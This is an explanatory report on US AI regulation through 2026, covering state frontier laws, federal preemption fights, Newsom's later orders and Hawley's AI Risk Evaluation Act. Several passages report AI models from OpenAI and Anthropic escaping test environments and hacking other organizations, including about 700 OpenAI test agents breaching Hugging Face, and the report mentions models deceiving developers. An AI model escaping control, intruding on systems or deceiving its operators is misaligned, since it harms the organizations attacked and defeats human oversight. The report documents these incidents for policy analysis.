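| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois law, signed in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

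Only SB 53 was in force by December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Both copy SB 53's 24-hour deadline for reporting the most urgent incidents.

Illinois Republicans could vote for the bill on business grounds, even if they did not fear an AI takeover. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to copy California and New York to create a "de facto" national standard. A company that already complies in those two states can comply in Illinois at little extra cost, apart from the audit. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Pritzker blamed the lack of a federal law on politicians who were "captive to special interests". That charge is awkward because the industry's own lobbyists had encouraged the Illinois bill's basic design.

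These laws also have support beyond elected politicians on the left. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. People who accept such laws still disagree about audits, shutdowns and bans on release, the issues on which Newsom changed his mind.

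### Newsom returns to ideas he vetoed

In September 2026, after AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations, Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent organizations that can assess AI models for risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

Newsom went further on 18 September, when the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told officials to study a "kill switch" for frontier models, outside verification of companies' safety reports, and inspectors working inside the laboratories. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that some of these ideas came from the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

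The order also asked officials to widen the definition of a reportable incident to include cases in which a company loses control of a model, a direct result of the late changes to SB 53. Under New York's amended act, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer might not have to report a model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawmakers had narrowed the definition to spare companies from reporting trivial events, but the narrower version can also exclude the early warnings that the laws were meant to collect.

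*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, contains the officials' recommendations. Under these, the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations are in some respects stricter than SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut a model down but did not give officials emergency power to order a shutdown.

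Newsom attributed the change to the recent incidents and to Trump's reliance on the companies, which he compared to letting "the fox guard the henhouse". The incidents are a good reason to reconsider, because in 2024 the danger of a model escaping its developer's control was largely theoretical. His political circumstances had also changed. Kuang describes him as a likely candidate for president in 2028, and AI safety gave him a clear contrast with Trump. The day after the White House renamed AI "Super Intelligence", Newsom signed an order declaring that California would keep calling it artificial intelligence.

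The new proposals partly address Newsom's 2024 objection that smaller models can also be dangerous, because the minimum standards would apply to every AI company. They are only recommendations so far, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide which of them become law.

California has also continued to legislate on societal harms. On 30 September Newsom signed bills that stop employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire someone and that protect doctors' freedom to overrule an AI tool, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Another of the bills addresses catastrophic risk without regulating AI models, by requiring companies that make synthetic genes to verify their customers and check their orders. Trump's action plan had also favored this precaution for federally funded research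 institutions.

### Texas, Florida and Utah

Republican-led states have regulated AI, but have mostly focused on children, consumers and the government's own use of it. In June 2025, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits making or using an AI system with intent to encourage suicide or crime, discriminate unlawfully or produce sexual images of children. State agencies must tell people when they are dealing with AI, and may not use it to give citizens social scores. The attorney general enforces the act, but must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation.

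The Texas law is poorly suited to preventing catastrophic risk because it requires intent. A developer that carelessly releases a model capable of helping a terrorist did not intend to help one. The act has no computation threshold, and it does not require frontier developers to publish a safety plan or report when a model escapes their control. It does apply to many small companies that California's frontier law does not cover, since a chatbot built to encourage self-harm is illegal in Texas regardless of how much it cost to train.

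Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed an AI "bill of rights" in December 2025. It would have let parents supervise their children's conversations with chatbots, required companies to tell customers when they were talking to a machine, and limited the use of AI in therapy and in deciding insurance claims. It would also have barred state agencies from using Chinese AI tools and protected residents from paying for data centers through their electricity bills. DeSantis argued that taking the power to make such rules away from the states would amount to a subsidy for large technology companies. The Florida Senate passed a version of his proposal in March 2026, but the House did not take it up before the regular session ended. The proposal dealt almost entirely with societal harms, so its failure shows little about how Florida Republicans would vote on a law about frontier AI.

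Utah came closer to such a law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, introduced House Bill 286 in 2026. It would have required frontier developers to publish plans for protecting public safety and children and to report serious incidents, and it would have barred them from punishing whistleblowers. It combined the main elements of SB 53 with the concern for children common in Republican bills. In February the White House told the state's Senate leadership that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died when the session ended in March.

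The administration objected to states regulating AI developers at all, and in Utah it opposed a bill by a legislator from its own party. The cost to companies is not a convincing explanation for that opposition. The largest developers were already publishing safety plans and reporting incidents under California's law, so Fiefia's bill would have added little to their work apart from the child-protection plans.

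## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

When the White House opposed Utah's bill in February 2026, no federal law prevented the state from passing it. Trump and Republican leaders in Congress had been trying to create one since the spring of 2025. Most Democrats resisted, but so did many Republicans, because the issue puts two of their party's principles in conflict. Republicans who mainly want government to leave business alone have reason to let Washington stop California from regulating AI companies, while those who mainly want states to govern themselves do not want Washington to have a power it could also use against Utah or Florida. Some Democrats would give up state laws in exchange for a strong federal one. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reported that Democrats generally favor heavier regulation but that lawmakers are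 "all over the map" within their own parties.

### Three forms of preemption

Congress could override state AI laws in three ways:

- **State-law moratorium:** States may not enforce their own AI laws for a fixed period, and no federal rule takes their place.
- **Replacement standard:** A federal rule applies everywhere, and states may not have their own rule on the same subject, even a stricter one. Critics call this a ceiling.
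- **Federal minimum:** A federal rule applies everywhere, but stricter state laws remain in force. Supporters call this a floor.

State legislators lose the same laws whether the federal government imposes a moratorium on state AI laws or replaces them with a federal standard. The public is better off with a federal standard because companies still have a legal duty, but how much better depends on what the standard requires. A standard that requires almost nothing of companies works much like a moratorium.

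### The 99–1 vote and the defense bill

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have covered state laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, while exempting laws that facilitate AI. That wording reached well beyond frontier models and would have made a state law on software that screens job applicants unenforceable, for example.

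Supporters put the provision in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. Such bills must also deal with federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the provision to withhold broadband funds from states that kept enforcing their AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated with him a five-year version that would have spared some laws protecting children and artists. She then abandoned the compromise and moved to strike the whole provision. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

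The vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Cruz still wanted to limit state laws when he voted to remove the ban after the deal collapsed. Blackburn argued that Congress should not block state protections before passing its own, and she later proposed a national framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The senators rejected a ban that would have left nothing in place of state laws, and they did not vote on a federal standard to replace them.

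States kept legislating, and in the same month Scott Wiener proposed the transparency rules for AI companies that became part of SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard and suggested adding it to the annual defense bill. Few members of Congress want to vote against that bill, so it often includes measures that would fail on their own. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Republican, looked for a way to include preemption but gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. Trump signed his executive order about a week later.

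### How the December 2025 order works

In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argued that state laws create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on startups. He also objected that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false answers. The order calls for Congress to pass a national standard and directs officials to act against the most onerous state laws until it does.

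Its main instrument is an AI Litigation Task Force. The attorney general created it on 9 January 2026, one day before the deadline, in the Justice Department memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The attorney general or a deputy chairs it, and its members come from offices that include the Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office, which represents the government before the Supreme Court. Its only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

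The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of onerous state laws and say which ones the task force should challenge. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. The disclosure provision could threaten the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which mostly require companies to publish and report information.

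The order also uses federal funding to put pressure on states. States with laws on the list would lose their remaining "non-deployment" funds from a federal broadband program, meaning money not spent on building networks. Agencies must also consider attaching conditions to their discretionary grants, such as requiring a state with a listed law to agree not to enforce it while the grant lasts. Accepting a three-year grant on those terms would in effect suspend the law for three years. A state that refused the grant could keep enforcing its law, so the pressure depends on how badly the state needs the money.

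The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when a state law that requires changes to a model's truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers.

### Why an order cannot void a state law

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) describes the order as an attempt to establish "federal supremacy over state AI regulation". The Constitution makes federal law supreme, but an executive order directs only federal officials, not state officials such as New York's attorney general. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, as writing that "the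 president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

JD Supra's legal commentary *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress itself limited what states could regulate. According to the commentary, the task force has an effect only after the Commerce Department refers a law, the Justice Department sues and a court blocks the law. The order's text, however, lets the task force challenge laws that are not on the Commerce Department's list of referrals, though a court would still have to block them.

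The interstate commerce argument is also harder to win than the order implies. Courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden trade between states, even when Congress has not acted. But in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised most of the pigs. A state AI law is therefore not invalid just because it changes what companies do elsewhere.

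The funding conditions have a similar weakness. Congress created the broadband program, and officials may add only the conditions that Congress allows. The order reflects this limit by withholding money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC answered that the commission "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That claim is too broad, because rules that Congress has authorized can preempt state law. The objection is stronger against this proposal, since a policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, and a judge can read it differently.

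### The Colorado lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI went to court to challenge Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the only state law that Trump's order had singled out. The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April. The case was due to be the first test of the administration's claim that states had overreached.

The Justice Department argued that Colorado's AI act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the act required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races or sexes, but exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity. David Sacks wrote that models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department did not immediately respond when Axios asked whether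 the lawsuit was part of the work Trump had ordered.

Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes a federal complaint based on equal protection, without the interstate commerce claims that the order puts first. Even a complete victory would have had little effect on laws like SB 53, because a duty to report safety incidents does not require a company to treat anyone differently by race or sex.

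No judge ruled on the argument. Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the act against xAI while the court considered xAI's request to block it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. Both sides asked the court to suspend its deadlines because state lawmakers might replace the act. On 27 April a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

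On 14 May Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration saw much of a law it disliked repealed without having won a case. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it, and lawmakers had already postponed it once.

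Gibson (2026) still listed *xAI v. Weiser* as ongoing on 1 June. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute. Its review of a year of federal efforts mentions no other suit against a state AI law.

### The White House framework and the Obernolte-Trahan draft

The administration could not override state AI laws on its own, so it also asked Congress to act. On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump's order had ruled out asking Congress to preempt state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, and state rules on governments' own purchase and use of AI. Those exemptions removed some of the objections that had defeated the state-law moratorium, but EPIC still called the framework "light on protection and heavy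 on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a more detailed bargain on 4 June in a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal safety duties for frontier developers and barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

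The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a guide to the draft, says the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would no longer have their own versions, but their attorneys general could enforce the federal one and choose to receive the companies' confidential reports. Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. "Federalize" is still partly fair, because the draft would have replaced the duties it removed with similar ones.

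The draft would have replaced state laws on frontier safety with a federal standard, but it would not have done so for every state law it preempted. Trahan's guide lists a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would have kept reporting duties only for frontier developers, leaving smaller ones with none. It would also have preempted part of another California law, on watermarks in AI-made images, audio and video, and had NIST write voluntary standards instead. On those two subjects, the draft came close to a three-year moratorium on state laws.

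The line between developing a model and using it would also have caused disputes. The draft preserved state laws on the use of deployed models. A state could clearly require a chatbot to tell users that it is a machine, but if the state required the company to train the chatbot not to encourage self-harm, a court would have to decide whether that rule regulated development. The Future of Privacy Forum expected many such questions because state laws often cover both stages.

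The draft drew opposition from both parties. The House Democrats' commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the main federation of labor unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed its preemption clause. Scalise supported preemption but said he would look to the House Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill instead. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, rejected federal preemption outright.

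### From a ceiling to a floor

The same six sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees, including Energy and Commerce. The new bill would preempt only duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, whereas the June draft would have overridden any state law specifically on developing models.

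This won over some critics of the June draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions." Others still objected to any override of state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill for preempting state safeguards and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

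Trahan went further after Democrats won the midterm elections. On 19 November her office published a new summary that calls for "floor preemption". Under this approach, state laws that protect people more than the federal act would survive, and the federal rules would apply where a state had weaker laws or none. Meanwhile, Lieu's commission was preparing its own plan for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, which it had promised by the end of the year. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

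A federal minimum would still let any state add stricter rules, so it would give up much of what some of the bill's own sponsors wanted. Peters had praised the July version for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Trump would also have a reason to veto such a bill, because his order calls for one national standard, "not 50 discordant State ones".

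### What would happen to a 72-hour reporting rule

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require frontier developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The June draft would instead have used SB 53's deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours for the most urgent incidents. Suppose a developer discovers an incident in New York at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027. Both the state law and the federal rule cover it, and nobody is in imminent danger. The table uses the draft's 15 days for both kinds of federal rule.

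| Form of preemption | Does the 72-hour rule survive? | When must the developer report? | What applies in a state with no AI law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-law moratorium | No, New York cannot enforce it | Never | Nothing |
| Replacement standard | No | By 16 March, to CAISI | The 15-day federal rule |
| Federal minimum | Yes | By 9 a.m. on 4 March to New York, and by 16 March to CAISI | The 15-day federal rule |

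Trump's executive order would not by itself change any of these dates. The Commerce Department could call the New York law onerous and the Justice Department could sue, but the developer would still have to report by Thursday unless a court had blocked the law. An FCC reporting standard could change the deadline only if Congress had given the FCC authority over AI developers, which is doubtful because the agency regulates communications.

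In this example, a replacement standard could delay the report by up to 12 days. The delay matters if the incident reveals a flaw that other companies' models share, but it matters less if the developer needs the time to find out what happened, since a report after three days may contain little more than a guess. Either federal rule would benefit people in the many states without a frontier law, because nobody currently has to report incidents to their officials.

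Only the June draft's preemption clause would have expired after three years, so its federal duties would have continued. Unless Congress acted again, those duties would then have become a federal minimum, and New York could have had a 72-hour rule again.

A federal minimum is hard to apply because someone must decide which law protects people more. New York's deadline is shorter than the June draft's, but New York's law counts some incidents only if they cause death or injury, while the draft did not require actual harm. If a court compared the two laws one provision at a time, New York could keep its deadline for the incidents its law covers, and the federal rule would apply to the rest. If the court compared them as a whole, each side could claim to have the stronger law. Congress could avoid the problem by stating that a state may always set a shorter deadline.

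### One rulebook or fifty

Supporters of preemption argue that differing state laws hurt small firms most. If each state's AI law cost a company $50,000 in legal work, fifty different laws would cost it $2.5 million. That is half the revenue of a startup that earns $5 million, but only 0.025% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion.

This is a good argument against laws that apply to developers of every size, such as California's rule on training data. It is much weaker against the three frontier laws, most of whose duties apply only to large companies. When states copy one another, as these three did, the number of different rulebooks also grows more slowly than the number of state laws.

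The argument from interstate trade is stronger. A company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so it will probably design its safety procedures around the strictest large state. Texans then live with choices made by California legislators they cannot vote out. When the June draft appeared, Houchin added an international version of the argument, warning against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office. The existing frontier laws give her point little support, since they mostly require reports and plans.

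Opponents of preemption on the right, such as Roy, DeSantis and Doug Fiefia in Utah, want states to keep the power to protect their own residents. Many Democrats oppose it because they doubt that Congress will act. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and described state lawmakers as a backstop while Congress stalled. Carson is right that Congress stalled, and the absence of a federal law is a reason to reject a moratorium on state laws. It is a weaker reason to reject a bill that would create a federal law.

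If a federal standard replaces state AI laws, the dispute is over how much protection states should accept in return. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework so far but advised Congress not to pass it as written, preferring a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Steinhauser's test is sensible but hard to apply to a bill like the June draft, which strengthened one protection by adding licensed assessors and removed another by preempting the watermark rule.

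States can also try different rules and learn from the results. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, calls them "laboratories of democracy". Within a few years, comparisons should show whether California's 15-day reports or New York's 72-hour ones are more useful, and whether Illinois's audits find problems that companies had missed. A federal standard that replaced these laws now would prevent those comparisons.

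State experiments of this kind are better suited to testing paperwork requirements than to preventing catastrophes. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, the harm will spread beyond the state with the weakest law, and even one such disaster would be too harmful to accept as a way of learning which laws work. States also lack the classified intelligence that federal agencies can use to judge such threats. These are strong reasons for a federal rule on catastrophic risk, but they justify forbidding a stricter state rule only if it would interfere with the federal one. A developer that has to report to New York within 72 hours, for example, could still send the same report to CAISI.

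## The populist right: restraining AI against the president's policy

Some of the conservatives who fought preemption also want the federal government to restrain AI companies. They belong to the populist right, conservatives who distrust large technology companies and want limits on AI, often against President Trump's policy. Steve Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley and Marjorie Taylor Greene are among the best known, though their demands differ.

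Bannon, Trump's chief White House strategist in 2017, hosts the podcast *War Room*. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models before companies release them, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). The signatories wanted officials to treat such models as seriously as nuclear systems and aviation, because the models could help people design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure.

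Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has done most of the legislative work. He chairs two Senate subcommittees, so he can call hearings and demand documents. His office listed six of his AI bills when it republished his op-ed on jobs, data centers and children, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026).

Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia until January 2026, took a narrower position. Her objection concerned who may regulate AI and left open which rules she would support. In June 2025, she said of the plan to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, "This moratorium is not what President Trump ran on" (Salon, 2025). She had already voted for the House budget bill that contained the plan, and said afterwards that she had not known it was there. The bill had passed by 215 votes to 214, so it would have failed if she had voted against it.

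### Five grounds for restraint

Hawley starts his argument from religion and human dignity. In a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he attacked transhumanism, the belief that technology should free people from the limits of body and mind. He said that people are creatures, not gods, and that those who despise human weakness end up despising the weak. Several other speakers also denounced it, according to *The right’s looming war over AI* in the Christian magazine WORLD. In a February 2026 interview with the magazine Compact, Hawley named three principles he takes from Christianity: every person has dignity, work is sacred and the poor come first. He welcomes a cure for cancer but distrusts any attempt to remove human frailty altogether.

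The pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! objected that Hawley had made the AI boom sound like a transhumanist plot. The objection is fair about motives, because a company can build AI to cure disease or make money without wanting anyone to live forever. But Hawley's concern about work does not depend on companies' motives, since a truck driver replaced by a machine loses his job whatever its maker intended.

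He ranks job loss highest among AI's risks. He told Compact that a citizen needs work to be independent, and that a republic needs independent citizens. He therefore rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a cure for unemployment. In the 2025 speech he said that only humans should drive cars and trucks, and that companies should report each time they replace a worker with a machine. The driving rule would protect many of the 3.5 million truckers he mentioned, but he did not weigh this against the loss of cheaper freight and of any lives that safer automated driving could save.

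Hawley's most specific demands are meant to protect children. In September 2025 he held a hearing at which parents blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. He then demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, as his office announced in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). In one case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who first used ChatGPT for homework, allege that it urged him to hide his distress from them and coached him in how to die. Hawley's GUARD Act would allow criminal penalties for companies whose products make sexual advances to children or encourage them to harm themselves.

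The complaint about company power is older than the current AI boom. In an interview with the title *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (OPB, 2025), Bannon called Silicon Valley's leaders "oligarchs" with concentrated wealth and power. In November 2025 he said of AI executives, "I wouldn't trust these people to do anything," according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector* (2025). Hawley also raised company power at a 2023 Senate hearing, where he pressed Anthropic's Dario Amodei about a $300 million investment from Google. He feared that Google could put Anthropic's chatbot into its search engine and use it to steer people's attention, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley presses Anthropic CEO over Google stake and influence*.

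Hawley did not make loss of human control a leading argument for restraining AI until September 2026. In February he had left the technical and national security risks to people who knew more about them, and in June he wrote that the most dangerous frontier of AI "is your child's bedroom". His emphasis changed more than his legislation, since his main safety bill, from 2025, already directed officials to study whether AI could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence.

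### Where the argument comes from

The populists' argument has five premises. Some come from worries that AI safety researchers share, and others from long-standing conservative complaints about technology companies.

| Premise | Among safety researchers | Among older conservative critics of technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced AI may escape human control. | The central concern | Rarely raised |
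| 2. AI is harming children and will take people's work. | Many agree but treat these as separate problems | Harm to children was already a complaint about social media |
| 3. A few companies have too much power and put profit first. | Many blame competition more than bad character | The central complaint |
| 4. Human dignity matters more than efficiency or a longer life. | Opinions differ, and some hope AI will greatly extend life | Common among religious conservatives |
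| 5. Companies will not keep voluntary promises when money is at stake. | Common | Common |

The populists conclude that government must inspect powerful models before release and hold companies responsible for harm, and that states must remain free to act in the meantime.

Safety researchers can support that conclusion without sharing every premise, but the two groups would disagree about what counts as success. If a company proved that its AI would always obey its owners, many researchers would be relieved, but Hawley would have more reason to worry because the company could replace workers and gain power more dependably. Breaking the company into ten competitors would ease his complaint about concentration but could increase the danger of losing control of AI, since ten firms might race harder than one. The two groups can most easily agree on inspection, because it helps with both problems.

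The populist right has begun to cooperate with AI safety organizations on restraining AI. On 16 September 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, joined AI safety organizations in signing a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories asked for binding standards written by government, independent audits, and a federal minimum that would leave states free to go further.

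### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who had proposed licenses with him in 2023, introduced their main safety bill on 29 September 2025. In Hawley's announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Blumenthal said that companies had "rushed to market" with products that often lacked basic testing.

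The text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used. The secretary of energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program, which would work as follows:

1. A developer that takes steps to start a training run above the threshold must join the program.
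2. If the department asks, the developer must hand over the system's code, training data, weights and design.
3. The department offers classified tests. Its red teams try to defeat the model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would, and outside assessors also examine the model where feasible.
4. The department gives the developer a formal report on the risks.
5. The developer may release the model if it has taken part and supplied what the department requested.

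The bill does not require a model to pass the tests, so a company could find that its model helps novices make nerve gas and still release it without violating the act. This makes the bill weaker than the approval Bannon asked for and the licenses Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023. But in practice the department could delay a release by asking for more material, because the bill sets no deadline for its requests.

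Anyone who refused to take part, or released a covered model without complying, would owe at least $1 million per day of violation, with no maximum. A 30-day violation would cost at least $30 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps penalties for large developers at $1 million per violation. The minimum alone might not deter the richest firms, since a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day.

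The department would study the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", a term that covers loss of control, use by foreign enemies, threats to critical infrastructure, attempts by a model to deceive its operators, and serious erosion of civil liberties, competition and labor markets. The definition of loss of control is broad enough to include any behavior contrary to instructions, so a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 would qualify. This breadth does little harm in a research program but would cause problems if a later law imposed fines for such incidents.

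Another gap is that the ban on release applies only when a developer gives outsiders access to a model, so a company could keep using a dangerous model internally. The company would still have to join the program, and officials could examine the model, but the bill would give them no power to stop the company from running it.

Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including any licensing. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", which would mean government ownership. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

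### Hawley's inquiry and the push for a vote

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) cites a report by outside investigators, who counted about 700 agents in the attack. In early September Hawley opened an investigation and sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by 1 October.

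Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). He also accused the company of leaving important details out of its public report. In the same letter, he cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. An OpenAI spokesperson told Kapko that the company had investigated extensively and published what it learned.

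The break-in is much firmer evidence than the 10% estimate because it happened and investigators could trace what the agents did. It shows that a leading company could lose control of its agents during a test, but not that such agents could kill everyone. Hawley's demand for records is justified even if the researchers' estimate is far too high.

Hawley's bill had meanwhile stalled. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action after the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, favored limits on state AI laws. In mid-September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote, according to Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that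 lasted until after the election. Blumenthal was still asking senators to support the bill on 30 September.

That day Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Three of the five witnesses led organizations that test AI models for dangerous behavior or forecast where AI is heading. Altman declined to attend, and OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday. Hawley used the hearing to promote a second approach, a liability bill he had announced the day before. It would make companies liable for designing AI recklessly and users liable for deploying it recklessly. If an AI product crashes a hospital or a bank, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible," as quoted in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

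To prove recklessness, a victim usually has to show that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The OpenAI test, as Hawley described it, would meet that standard, but a company that never looked for the danger could be harder to sue. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged Congress to adopt strict liability, which would avoid that problem. Hawley also wanted to make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to AI companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Ohm warned that some of those laws require proof of intent, a requirement Congress wrote with human criminals in mind.

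### Bannon and Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly

In December 2025, Bannon said that technology executives "unite the populist left and right" against them, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*. On 15 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, brought figures from both camps together at its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Bannon took the stage after Bernie Sanders.

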